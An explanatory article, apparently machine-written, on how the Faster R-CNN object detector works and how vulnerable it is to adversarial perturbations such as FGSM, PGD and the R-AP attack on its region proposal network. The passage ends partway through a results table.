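# Faster R-CNN and adversarial perturbation: how robust two-stage object detectors are

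## Object detection and adversarial perturbation: the basics

Object detection is the task of locating every object of certain kinds in an image and naming its class. Given a frame from a car's camera, for example, a detector draws a labelled box around each pedestrian and vehicle. Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, does this in two stages. It first picks out regions that probably contain an object, then classifies each region and tightens the box around it. Faster designs have appeared since, but Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, still name it and the one-stage detector YOLOv3 as the two that researchers studying attacks use most. Like other neural networks that process images, Faster R-CNN is vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. An attacker can make it miss objects, mislabel them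 or report objects that are not there by slightly altering the pixels in a pattern computed for that purpose.

### What a detector outputs

For each object it reports, a detector gives a box, a class and a confidence score. Four numbers define the box, commonly its height, its width and the coordinates of one corner or the centre. The class comes from a fixed list, and the score runs from 0 to 1. Some detectors add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any class. Researchers run most of these experiments on two image collections, PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and COCO. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) reports that COCO images contain seven labelled objects on average and that the fullest training image contains 63.

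The detector's backbone, usually a network first trained to classify images, converts the picture into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing that part of the image. The detector uses this map to predict far more candidate boxes than it will output, most of them on empty background or overlapping on the same object. A confidence threshold then removes the weak candidates, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates.

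Most detectors predict boxes as corrections to initial guesses, as Carion and colleagues observe. Detectors differ mainly in where these guesses come from. In a two-stage detector, the first stage computes them from the image as region proposals. In a one-stage detector, the designer fixes them in advance, either as anchors (reference boxes of set size and shape at every position of the feature map) or as a grid of possible object centres, and the detector predicts classes and boxes together in a single pass. Faster R-CNN also uses anchors, but only in its first stage.

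Four one-stage designs recur in the robustness literature:

- **SSD.** Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, attached a few "default boxes", their name for anchors, to every cell of several feature maps, and trained the network to predict class scores and a correction for each.
- **YOLO.** Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell predicts two boxes, 98 in all. Many later versions carry the name, some with anchors and some without.
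- **FCOS.** This detector has no anchors. At each location of the feature map, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes it, FCOS predicts class scores, the distances to the four sides of the box, and a "center-ness" score for how near the location is to the object's middle. It still needs NMS.
- **The DETR family.** Carion and colleagues' DETR uses a transformer to output a fixed-size set of predictions. Training matches each true object to exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates, so DETR needs neither anchors nor NMS.

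Winter and colleagues classify DETR as a one-stage detector, while *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) treats it as a separate paradigm. A comparison of "one-stage" with "two-stage" detectors may therefore include DETR or leave it out, so the reader has to check which detectors were compared.

Single-pass detectors were originally attractive because they were fast. Liu and colleagues ran SSD at 59 frames per second on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, compared with 7 for Faster R-CNN, and SSD was also slightly more accurate.

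### How researchers score detections

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 6,400 and the IoU to 0.47. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for small objects. A sideways error of 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.92 for a 100-pixel box and 0.43 for a 10-pixel box.

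NMS also uses IoU. Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the best remaining box. If two boxes have an IoU of 0.67, NMS would delete the lower-scoring one at a threshold of 0.5 but keep both at 0.7.

A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true object reaches a chosen threshold, usually 0.5. Each true object can be matched to only one detection, so a duplicate counts as a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. If an image shows four dogs and the detector returns five dog boxes, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

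Both figures depend on the confidence threshold, and lowering it usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across thresholds. To compute it, one ranks all detections of a class across the test set by confidence, calculates precision and recall at each rank, and averages the precision over the range of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. AP50 is AP with a required IoU of at least 0.5.

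Papers define mAP differently. Winter and colleagues use it for the mean AP over classes, generally at an IoU of 0.5, which is the same as AP50. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reserve the term for a score that also averages over several IoU thresholds, the usual practice on COCO. Because a stricter threshold can only lower AP, a detector's COCO-style score is below its AP50, and the two can't be compared directly.

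### Adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in their 2013 work on image classifiers, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that would maximise the network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to alter the classification.

The search is ordinary training turned around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a loss L, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase that loss:

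maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the detector, x the image, y its true boxes and classes, and δ the perturbation. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Limiting this largest change is most common, but δ can also be measured by its Euclidean length or the number of pixels it changes.

An ordinary digital image stores each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 4 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 4, about 1.6% of the range. A budget of ε = 8 allows about 3.1%, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. In papers that use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the same budgets appear as 4/255 and 8/255. Changes of this size are hard to notice in a busy photograph, although Winter and colleagues point out that the largest change to a pixel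 is a doubtful model of what the human eye notices.

They also found that papers use ε differently. In one attack it is a strict bound on the finished image, in another it limits each step of the computation, and a third attack, run with ε = 5, produced changes of up to 7.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why such small changes matter, starting with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. No single input changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 800 × 600 pixels has 1.44 million of them. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its sign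 matches the weight's sign only about half the time. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the idea in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. This requires one backward pass through the network.

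Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(xₜ), y)))

The step size is α, and Π clips each value back to within ε of the original. In practice the attacker also clips values to the range 0 to 255 to keep the image valid. Li and colleagues, for example, use 20 steps with α = ε/4. At ε = 8, each step moves a pixel value by 2, so four steps in one direction reach the limit, and the other sixteen can adjust the perturbation as the gradient changes.

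PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points within the budget and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images (handwritten digits and 32 × 32 photographs) and may not apply to detectors. A detector's accuracy under PGD is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest attack with the same budget.

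### Why a detector is a different target from a classifier

A classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack on it either changes that answer or fails. A detector gives many answers, each with a position as well as a class. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write its training loss as a sum of three terms:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_class

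Faster R-CNN's training loss is a sum of terms that penalise errors about whether an object is present, where it is and what it is. An attacker can increase the whole sum and accept whatever errors result, or target one term to cause a particular kind of error.

In a *vanishing* attack, the detector stops reporting an object that is there, and recall falls. *Mislabelling* leaves the box in place but changes its class, which counts as both a missed object of the true class and a false positive of the predicted class. *Fabrication* adds boxes where there are no objects. *Displacement* moves or resizes a box. This affects AP50 only if the box's IoU with the true box drops below 0.5, which produces both a missed object and a false positive.

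Chow and colleagues show that some of these attacks are closely related. To make objects vanish, the attacker computes the objectness loss as if the image contained no objects, then lowers it. To fabricate objects, the attacker raises the same loss. To mislabel objects, the attacker replaces the true class with a false one in the ground truth, keeps the boxes unchanged, and lowers the loss against this altered ground truth.

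The surplus of candidate boxes makes vanishing attacks harder. Suppose a perturbation pushes the best box on a pedestrian below the confidence threshold. NMS would have deleted that box's neighbours, but with the best box gone, one of them can take its place. To erase the pedestrian, the attacker has to suppress every candidate that overlaps the pedestrian enough to count as a detection.

A drop in AP50 does not show whether objects vanished or changed class. Some fabricated objects also barely affect AP, because false boxes that rank below all the true ones do not lower it. Winter and colleagues therefore add two measures: AP with all classes merged into one, so that only finding the object matters, and the share of true objects that the detector both locates and labels correctly.

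### What the attacker knows and what the attacker may change

FGSM and PGD require access to the model to compute the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the detector's architecture and parameters. This is the hardest test of a defence, but the least realistic for an outsider attacking a commercial product. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and has two main options. One is to send the detector many images and adjust the perturbation according to the boxes and scores it returns. The other is to compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial access, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

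Most attacks are image-specific, so the attacker must solve a new optimisation problem for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once from a set of training images and can then add to any image. Nguyen and colleagues note that universal perturbations are harder to construct and generally less effective, but the attacker needs no further access to the model once the pattern exists, which makes them more of a practical threat.

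The budget ε limits perturbations that spread over the whole image. An adversarial patch is instead confined to a small region, typically a rectangle, where the attacker may change the pixels by any amount. The patch is usually easy to see. An attacker can print it and stick it on a real object, whereas a whole-image perturbation normally requires access to the digital image after capture.

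## How Faster R-CNN turns an image into detections

Faster R-CNN is the third in a series of detectors that began with R-CNN. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, took about 2,000 candidate regions per image from selective search, a hand-designed algorithm that merges neighbouring patches of similar appearance. They stretched each region to 227 × 227 pixels and ran a classification network on each one separately. With VGG-16, a larger 16-layer network, this took 47 seconds per image, according to Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*. Fast R-CNN ran the network once on the whole image and took each region's features from the resulting map, which reduced the time to about 0.3 seconds. Selective search, at roughly 1.5 seconds, was then the slowest step. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, replaced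 it with a small network, the region proposal network (RPN), which uses the same feature map and adds only 10 milliseconds. The complete detector processed about five images per second.

### From pixels to anchors

The detector first resizes the image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. A backbone network then turns the resized image into a feature map, whose neighboring positions are 16 pixels apart in that image. The main version uses VGG-16 as the backbone, and many of the experiments use a smaller network called ZF. For a 1000 × 600 image, the map has about 60 × 40 = 2,400 positions, and with VGG-16 each position holds 512 numbers.

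The RPN slides a 3 × 3 window over this map. At each position, it reduces the features in the window to 512 numbers (256 with ZF). One layer uses these numbers to compute objectness scores, and another uses them to compute boxes. The weights are the same at every position, so if an object moves by 16 pixels, its proposals move with it.

Nine anchors are centred on each position, one for each combination of three areas (128², 256² and 512² pixels) and three aspect ratios (1:1, 1:2 and 2:1). For each anchor, the RPN outputs two scores (object and not object) and four offsets, which makes 54 numbers per position.

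With VGG-16, the RPN's outputs at one position depend on a square of the image 228 pixels wide. That is less than half the width of the largest square anchor, so the RPN has to infer the extent of a big object from its middle. A single pixel lies inside the squares of (228/16)² ≈ 200 positions, so changing it can affect the scores and boxes of about 1,800 anchors.

The offsets describe how to move and stretch the anchor to fit the object:

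t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a

t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a

t_w = log(w / w_a)

t_h = log(h / h_a)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the predicted box's centre, w and h are its width and height, and the subscript a marks the same quantities for the anchor. Suppose the RPN outputs t_x = 0.25, t_y = 0, t_w = 0.2 and t_h = −0.1 for a 128 × 128 anchor centred at (400, 300). The centre moves right by 0.25 × 128 = 32 pixels, the width becomes 128 × e^0.2 ≈ 156 and the height becomes 128 × e^−0.1 ≈ 116.

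Because the offsets are relative to the anchor's size, the same error in t_x reduces a box's overlap with its object equally at every size. An error of 0.25 shifts a 128-pixel box by 32 pixels and a 512-pixel box by 128 pixels, and in both cases the IoU of a box that matched its object exactly drops to 0.6.

### Training the RPN

For training, an anchor is labelled positive if its IoU with some true box is above 0.7. The anchor with the highest IoU for a given true box is also positive, even below 0.7, so that every object has at least one positive anchor. Any other anchor is negative if its IoU is below 0.3 with every true box. The remaining anchors are not used in training.

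The loss for one image is

L = (1/N_cls) Σᵢ L_cls(pᵢ, pᵢ*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σᵢ pᵢ* L_reg(tᵢ, tᵢ*)

The index i runs over the anchors in the training sample. The predicted probability that anchor i holds an object is pᵢ, and the label pᵢ* is 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. L_cls is the log loss, −log pᵢ for a positive anchor and −log(1 − pᵢ) for a negative one. The vector tᵢ holds the predicted offsets, and tᵢ* holds the offsets that would produce the true box. Since pᵢ* multiplies the second term, only positive anchors contribute to the box loss.

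L_reg is the "smooth L1" loss, which Girshick introduced for Fast R-CNN. For each of the four offsets, with error d, it equals 0.5d² if |d| < 1 and |d| − 0.5 otherwise. The magnitude of its slope never exceeds 1, so a very large error in an offset produces no larger a gradient than a moderate one.

Ren and colleagues set N_cls to 256, N_reg to about 2,400 and λ to 10, which gives the classification and regression terms nearly equal weights of 1/256 and about 1/240. Changing λ had little effect on accuracy. With VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, mAP was 68.9% at λ = 1, 69.9% at λ = 10 and 69.1% at λ = 100.

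Most anchors lie on background, so a loss over all of them would mainly train the RPN to predict "no object". Training therefore samples 256 anchors at random from each image, at most half of them positive, and adds extra negatives when there are too few positives to make up half.

The way this loss labels and samples anchors also affects an attacker who tries to raise it. Anchors with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7 add nothing to the loss, but they can still produce good proposals at test time once the offsets have moved them. If the attack code keeps the random sampling, the gradient changes from run to run.

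### From 20,000 anchors to 300 proposals

On the 1000 × 600 image, 60 × 40 positions with nine anchors each give 21,600 anchors, which Ren and colleagues round to 20,000. Many extend past the edge of the image. For example, a 512 × 512 anchor fits vertically only if its centre lies in a band 88 pixels high. Training ignores every anchor that crosses the border, which leaves about 6,000. When Ren and colleagues included the border-crossing anchors, these anchors caused large errors that the network could not correct, and training did not converge. At test time the RPN uses all the anchors and clips any proposal that extends past the edge.

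NMS then removes any proposal whose IoU with a proposal of higher objectness score exceeds 0.7. It ignores class because the RPN doesn't predict classes. The threshold is lenient, so the roughly 2,000 proposals that remain often include several for the same object. The second stage trains on these 2,000, but at test time it receives only the 300 with the highest scores, about 1.5% of the original anchors.

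### The RoI head

Proposals differ in size and shape, but the RoI head needs a fixed-size input. RoI pooling, which Girshick introduced with Fast R-CNN, produces this input. It projects each proposal onto the feature map, divides the projected region into a grid, usually 7 × 7, and takes the largest value in each cell, separately for each channel. A proposal of 320 × 224 pixels covers 20 × 14 positions on the feature map, so each cell spans roughly 3 × 2 positions. With VGG-16, the output is 7 × 7 × 512 for every proposal.

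Fully connected layers process these numbers and end in two outputs. One is a probability for each of the K classes plus background. The other is a set of four offsets for each class, defined as in the RPN except that they are relative to the proposal instead of the anchor. The loss for one proposal is

L = −log p_u + λ [u ≥ 1] L_loc(t^u, v)

where u is the true class (0 for background), p_u the probability that the head gives it, t^u the predicted offsets for that class and v the correct ones. The bracket equals 1 for an object and 0 for background, so background proposals have no box loss. L_loc is again smooth L1, and λ is 1.

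Girshick trained on 64 proposals per image. A quarter of them had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true object and were labeled with that object's class. The rest, whose highest IoU with any true object was between 0.1 and 0.5, were labeled as background. For COCO, Ren and colleagues lowered the minimum IoU for background proposals from 0.1 to 0, which improved AP50.

Faster R-CNN has four loss terms: objectness and box offsets in the RPN, and class and box offsets in the head (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

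At test time, the detector refines each of the 300 proposals separately for every class. This produces 6,000 boxes on PASCAL VOC and 24,000 on COCO, nearly all with very low scores. A final NMS then removes overlapping boxes within each class, using a stricter threshold than the first NMS. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) gives 0.3 as the default threshold and 0.5 as a later improvement. Because the final NMS never compares boxes of different classes, the detector can report the same region as both a dog and a cat.

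### How far the second stage depends on the first

Ren and colleagues ran experiments that bear on how well the second stage can still detect objects when an attack ruins the proposals, although they were not studying attacks. They trained a Fast R-CNN detector with the ZF backbone on selective search proposals, froze it, and varied only the proposals it received at test time. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on PASCAL VOC 2007.

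| Proposals at test time | Number | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective search, as in training | 2,000 | 58.7 |
| RPN, highest objectness scores | 300 | 56.8 |
| RPN, highest objectness scores | 100 | 55.1 |
| RPN, without NMS | 6,000 | 55.2 |
| RPN, no scores, chosen at random | 1,000 | 55.8 |
| RPN, no scores, chosen at random | 300 | 51.4 |
| RPN, no scores, chosen at random | 100 | 44.6 |
| RPN, no box regression (plain anchors) | 300 | 52.1 |
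| RPN, no box regression (plain anchors) | 1,000 | 51.3 |

The baseline is the 56.8% in the second row. Ren and colleagues say this differs from the selective search result because training and testing used different proposals.

Objectness scores matter most when few proposals reach the second stage. With 100 proposals, choosing them at random instead of by score lowers accuracy by 10.5 points. With 1,000, random choice leaves the detector one point below the baseline, because a random thousand boxes will usually include a usable one for most objects, and the second stage can recognise background without the scores.

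The detector is still vulnerable to an attack on the scores. Selecting boxes at random is equivalent to ranking them by scores that carry no information, but an attacker can do more damage by pushing the boxes on real objects to the bottom of the ranking. Even a pool of 1,000 might then contain none of them.

Removing the box regression from the region proposal network lowers mAP by 4.7 points. The detection head also refines boxes, and it evidently corrects much of the poor fit of the plain anchors, although this is a weak test because an IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts loosely fitting boxes.

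A better first stage can also improve detection on its own. When Ren and colleagues used VGG-16 to compute the proposals and kept the same ZF detector, mAP rose from 56.8% to 59.2%.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the first stage improves accuracy. In a one-stage version, the Fast R-CNN network directly classified about 20,000 fixed windows with the same three sizes and three shapes as the anchors. They report an mAP of 53.8% for this version and 58.7% for the two-stage detector with the same backbone. Computing the features at five image scales raised the one-stage result only to 53.9%. They attribute the gap to the second stage pooling its features from a box that already fits the object, whereas a fixed window takes in background or cuts off parts of the object.

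This comparison uses the same backbone for both versions, which few later ones do. But it measures accuracy on clean images, and the one-stage version imitated OverFeat, an early sliding-window detector. SSD, which was designed as a one-stage detector, overtook Faster R-CNN on the same dataset within months.

### Where gradients stop

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of some loss with respect to the pixels. Gradients can pass through the detector's convolutions, fully connected layers and offset formulas, but not through its selection steps.

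NMS and top-300 selection either keep a box or delete it. A tiny change in an objectness score usually doesn't change which boxes are kept, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally it swaps one box for another, and the output jumps. The objectness scores are used only to rank boxes and aren't passed to the RoI head, so no gradient flows from the final class scores back to them.

The coordinates of the proposals are a subtler case. They do affect the head's output, since they determine which features it receives, and they are themselves computed from the image. A complete gradient would include this path. Ren and colleagues describe three ways of training the two stages together, which differ in how they treat it:

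- **Alternating training.** This is the method behind the results in their paper. They train the RPN, then train a separate detector on its proposals, then retrain the RPN's own layers on top of the detector's backbone, and finally retrain the detector's own layers. The proposals are fixed data whenever the detector trains, so the question of a gradient never comes up.
- **Approximate joint training.** Both stages train at once, and the gradients of both losses add up in the shared backbone. The proposals still count as constants in each step, and the derivative with respect to their coordinates is simply left out. Accuracy was close to that of alternating training, in 25–50% less time.
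- **Non-approximate joint training.** This would include the missing derivative, but it needs a pooling layer that responds smoothly to the position of the box.

RoI pooling rounds the box to whole positions of the feature map, so a small shift in the box usually does not change the output. *Instance-aware Semantic Segmentation via Multi-task Network Cascades* (2015) introduced RoI warping, a layer that responds smoothly because it interpolates between neighbouring positions. Two years later, He and colleagues still used the approximation of ignoring the gradient with respect to the box coordinates when they trained Mask R-CNN jointly, even though their pooling layer also interpolated.

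RoI pooling passes gradients back only to the feature position that supplied the maximum in each grid cell. For the 320 × 224 proposal above, at most 49 of 280 positions in each channel receive a gradient. Other proposals that overlap the same area have their maxima elsewhere, and Girshick's rule adds up the gradients from all proposals.

The gradient of the final classification loss is therefore incomplete for an attacker. It indicates how to change the features inside the current proposals, but omits how that change affects which proposals are selected and where they lie. After each PGD step, the detector computes new proposals, some of which may be boxes that the last step did nothing to suppress. However, the attacker can add the RPN's own losses to the objective, and their gradients reach the pixels through the RPN and the backbone without crossing any selection step. The breaks in the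 gradient make attacks on Faster R-CNN more awkward to set up, but there is no reason to count them as a defence.

### What later versions changed

Most robustness studies attack a newer configuration than the 2015 one, with a residual network (ResNet) as the backbone. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, which keeps networks of 50 or 101 layers trainable. Ren and colleagues report that replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-101 raised AP50 on the COCO validation images from 41.5% to 48.4%, and the stricter COCO-style score from 21.2% to 27.2%.

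The next addition was the feature pyramid network (FPN). A deep backbone produces a series of maps. The early ones are fine-grained but hold little information about what an object is, while the late ones are coarse but hold more. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, started from the last map and added an enlarged copy of each map to the next finer one, down to a map with a step of 4 pixels. This produces maps with steps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, all informative about object classes. Another map, with a step of 64 pixels, is used only by the RPN.

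With FPN, each level has anchors of a single size, from 32² pixels on the finest map to 512² on the coarsest, in three shapes. The 1000 × 600 image would have about 150,000 anchors instead of the 21,600 given above. Lin and colleagues, who resized images to a shorter side of 800 pixels, report about 200,000. They passed 2,000 proposals to the second stage in training and 1,000 at test time, compared with 300 in the original, so an attack tuned to remove 300 proposals would have more to remove.

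The size of a proposal determines which map supplies its features:

k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋

A 224 × 224 pixel proposal uses level 4, which has a stride of 16 pixels, and a 112 × 112 pixel proposal uses level 3, which has a stride of 8. Small and large objects in the same image therefore reach the head through different layers of the backbone.

Lin and colleagues found that, with a ResNet-50 backbone, FPN raised AP50 on COCO from 53.1% to 56.9% and COCO-style AP from 31.6% to 33.9%. The proposals improved more, with recall at 1,000 proposals rising by 8 points overall and by almost 13 for small objects. The detector also became faster because its head no longer contained the last stage of the ResNet and shrank to two fully connected layers.

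The third change, RoIAlign by He and colleagues, removes the rounding in RoI pooling. If the left edge of a proposal is at pixel 200, it falls at position 12.5 on a feature map with a step of 16 pixels. Rounding that position moves the edge by 8 pixels, a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel object. RoIAlign keeps the fraction. It computes the features at four points in each grid cell by interpolating between the nearest map positions, then takes their average or maximum.

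RoIAlign mainly improves how precisely the boxes fit. On a coarse map with a step of 32 pixels, it raised box AP by 2.6 points at an IoU of 0.5 and by 9.5 points at 0.75. With FPN, whose maps are finer, He and colleagues reported modest gains in the COCO-style score of 1.1 points in one comparison and 0.5 in another.

Relatives of Faster R-CNN, including Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, also appear as targets in the robustness literature. Mask R-CNN, for which He and colleagues devised RoIAlign, adds a third output to the head that marks which pixels belong to the object. It keeps the first stage of Faster R-CNN, and training with masks improved box accuracy by 0.9 points even when the predicted masks were not used. Cascade R-CNN uses several heads in sequence. Each head refines the boxes from the previous one and is trained with a stricter IoU threshold for what counts as an object.

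R-FCN does nearly all of the second stage's computation in layers that run once over the whole image. These layers output score maps for the different parts of an object, such as its top left or bottom right, and the detector only has to pool each proposal's scores from these maps. R-FCN lacks the fully connected layers of the standard head, so an attack written for those layers does not apply to it, whereas an attack on the RPN carries over to all three relatives.

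### How widely Faster R-CNN is still used

In November 2025, NeurIPS gave Ren and colleagues its Test of Time award for the Faster R-CNN paper, published ten years earlier. NeurIPS (2025) counted more than 56,700 citations of the paper. Universities still teach the detector, and *The R-CNN Family* (Pu, 2026) takes students through its development step by step.

Recent surveys treat Faster R-CNN as current technology. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes it as one of the standard methods in object detection, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) calls it a leading choice where accuracy matters most. The second judgement is out of date. The best Faster R-CNN that He and colleagues reported in 2017 scored 37.3 on COCO, while Roboflow's *Faster R-CNN vs RF-DETR* gives 59.9 for the largest version of RF-DETR, a transformer-based detector released in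 2025. Roboflow is promoting its own model, and the two scores come from different COCO test images, but neither fact could explain a gap of more than 22 points. Faster R-CNN's designers seem to agree. In their award lecture, *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) placed one-stage detectors and then transformers in the chapters after their own.

Faster R-CNN is still easy to obtain for use in products. MathWorks offers functions for training and running it with its commercial software, and PyTorch's *Faster R-CNN* documentation lists ready-made versions with a ResNet-50 and FPN backbone, with or without pre-trained weights. JetBrains' practitioner's guide from July 2026, *Best Object Detection Models for Machine Learning in 2026*, still lists Faster, Mask and Cascade R-CNN alongside YOLO as examples of convolutional detectors. Roboflow recommends Faster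 R-CNN for offline or server-side work, where slow responses are acceptable. In 2015, Ren and colleagues already cited a commercial system at Pinterest that used it. There seems to be no public count of how many products run the detector today, and its availability in software libraries is weak evidence of deployment.

DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, calls Faster R-CNN a common baseline in its guide to detectors. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 are also the usual targets in studies of adversarial attacks. Results on Faster R-CNN are therefore easy to compare with earlier work, but they may not apply to the transformer-based detectors that are now the most accurate.

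## Attacks on the region proposal network

The RoI head examines only the boxes it receives from the RPN. If no proposal lies near a pedestrian, Faster R-CNN will miss the pedestrian however good the head is. This happens even without an attacker. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors applied to unfamiliar kinds of images, describes RPNs that propose too few boxes, or boxes of the wrong size, when scenes differ from those in training. Adapting the later stages does not recover the missed objects. According to the survey, one-stage detectors have a similar problem, because their anchors are also tuned to the training data.

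The RPN is also an attractive target because R-FCN, Mask R-CNN and other relatives of Faster R-CNN use the same RPN design. A perturbation that disables the RPN might therefore work against a detector whose second stage the attacker has never seen. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack based on this idea, called R-AP. Later attacks, including the printed patterns of Universal Physical Camouflage, also target the RPN.

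### How R-AP works

R-AP requires white-box access to an RPN but no knowledge of the second stage. It targets only "positive" proposals, which have an IoU above 0.1 with a ground-truth box and an objectness score above 0.4. This IoU threshold is much lower than the 0.7 used to train the RPN, so the attack also covers boxes that overlap an object only slightly.

The label loss lowers the objectness of these proposals:

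L_label = Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j, and zⱼ is 1 if the proposal is positive and 0 otherwise. The attacker minimises this sum.

Suppose a proposal on a pedestrian starts with a score of 0.9, so its term in the sum is log 0.9 = −0.11. As the perturbation lowers the score, the term falls to −0.69 at 0.5 and −0.92 just above 0.4. Below 0.4 the proposal no longer counts as positive and its term disappears, so the total loss jumps up by 0.92 when the attack succeeds on this proposal. The jump does not hinder the attack, because the attack uses only the gradient and its next steps work on the proposals still above the threshold. If the score later climbs back above 0.4, the proposal re-enters the sum.

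A drawback of the logarithm is that the label loss has the smallest gradient for the proposals the RPN scores highest. The RPN computes s by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, and the derivative of log s with respect to that raw score is 1 − s. This is 0.5 when s is 0.5, 0.1 when s is 0.9 and only 0.01 when s is 0.99.

The original Faster R-CNN passes the 300 highest-ranked proposals to the detection head, so a pedestrian's box with an objectness score of 0.3 still reaches the head unless 300 others outrank it.

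The shape loss attacks the position and size of the same proposals:

L_shape = Σⱼ zⱼ [(Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)²]

The four Δ terms are the offsets that the RPN predicts for the anchor, and τ is 100,000. An x offset of that size would move a 128-pixel anchor almost 13 million pixels to the right. The attack never gets near this target, which serves only to push the box right and down and make it larger. A small shift is enough to spoil a proposal, since moving a perfectly aligned box sideways by half its width cuts its IoU from 1 to 0.33.

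Because τ is so large, the derivative of the shape loss with respect to each offset is about −200,000, whereas the derivative of the label loss with respect to any raw objectness score is below 0.6. Li and colleagues add the two losses without weights, so if their code follows the published formulas, the shape loss should determine the direction of each step almost entirely. They don't report results for either loss alone, so the contribution of the label loss is unknown.

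Each step moves the image against the combined gradient g:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − 30 · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂)

R-AP clips pixel values to keep the image valid, as PGD does. In each step, PGD changes every value by the same amount, whereas R-AP changes values with larger gradients more and fixes the Euclidean length of the whole step at 30. A 640 × 480 colour image, a common size in COCO, has 921,600 values, so the root-mean-square change per step is only 0.03.

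R-AP stops after 210 steps, when no positive proposals remain, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls below 30 decibels. PSNR measures image quality from the average squared change, and 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels. Individual pixels can change by more than this. When Chow and colleagues ran R-AP on PASCAL VOC, the largest change was about 21 levels.

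Every run in the 2018 experiments ended at the 210-step limit, so the RPN still produced at least one positive proposal for every image, by the attack's loose definition. The PSNR rule was unlikely to apply, because even 210 steps in the same direction would change a 640 × 480 image by a root-mean-square of at most 6.6.

### What R-AP achieved

Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 random images from the COCO validation set. They computed a perturbation for each of five RPNs, taken from Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones, and also tried adding the five together at half strength. R-FCN served as an unseen target. The scores below are AP50, in percent.

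| Detector | Clean | Random noise | R-AP on its own RPN | R-AP on the VGG-16 RPN | Five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 37.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 47.1 | 46.5 | 11.0 | 34.8 | 26.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 10.5 | 47.9 | 31.3 |
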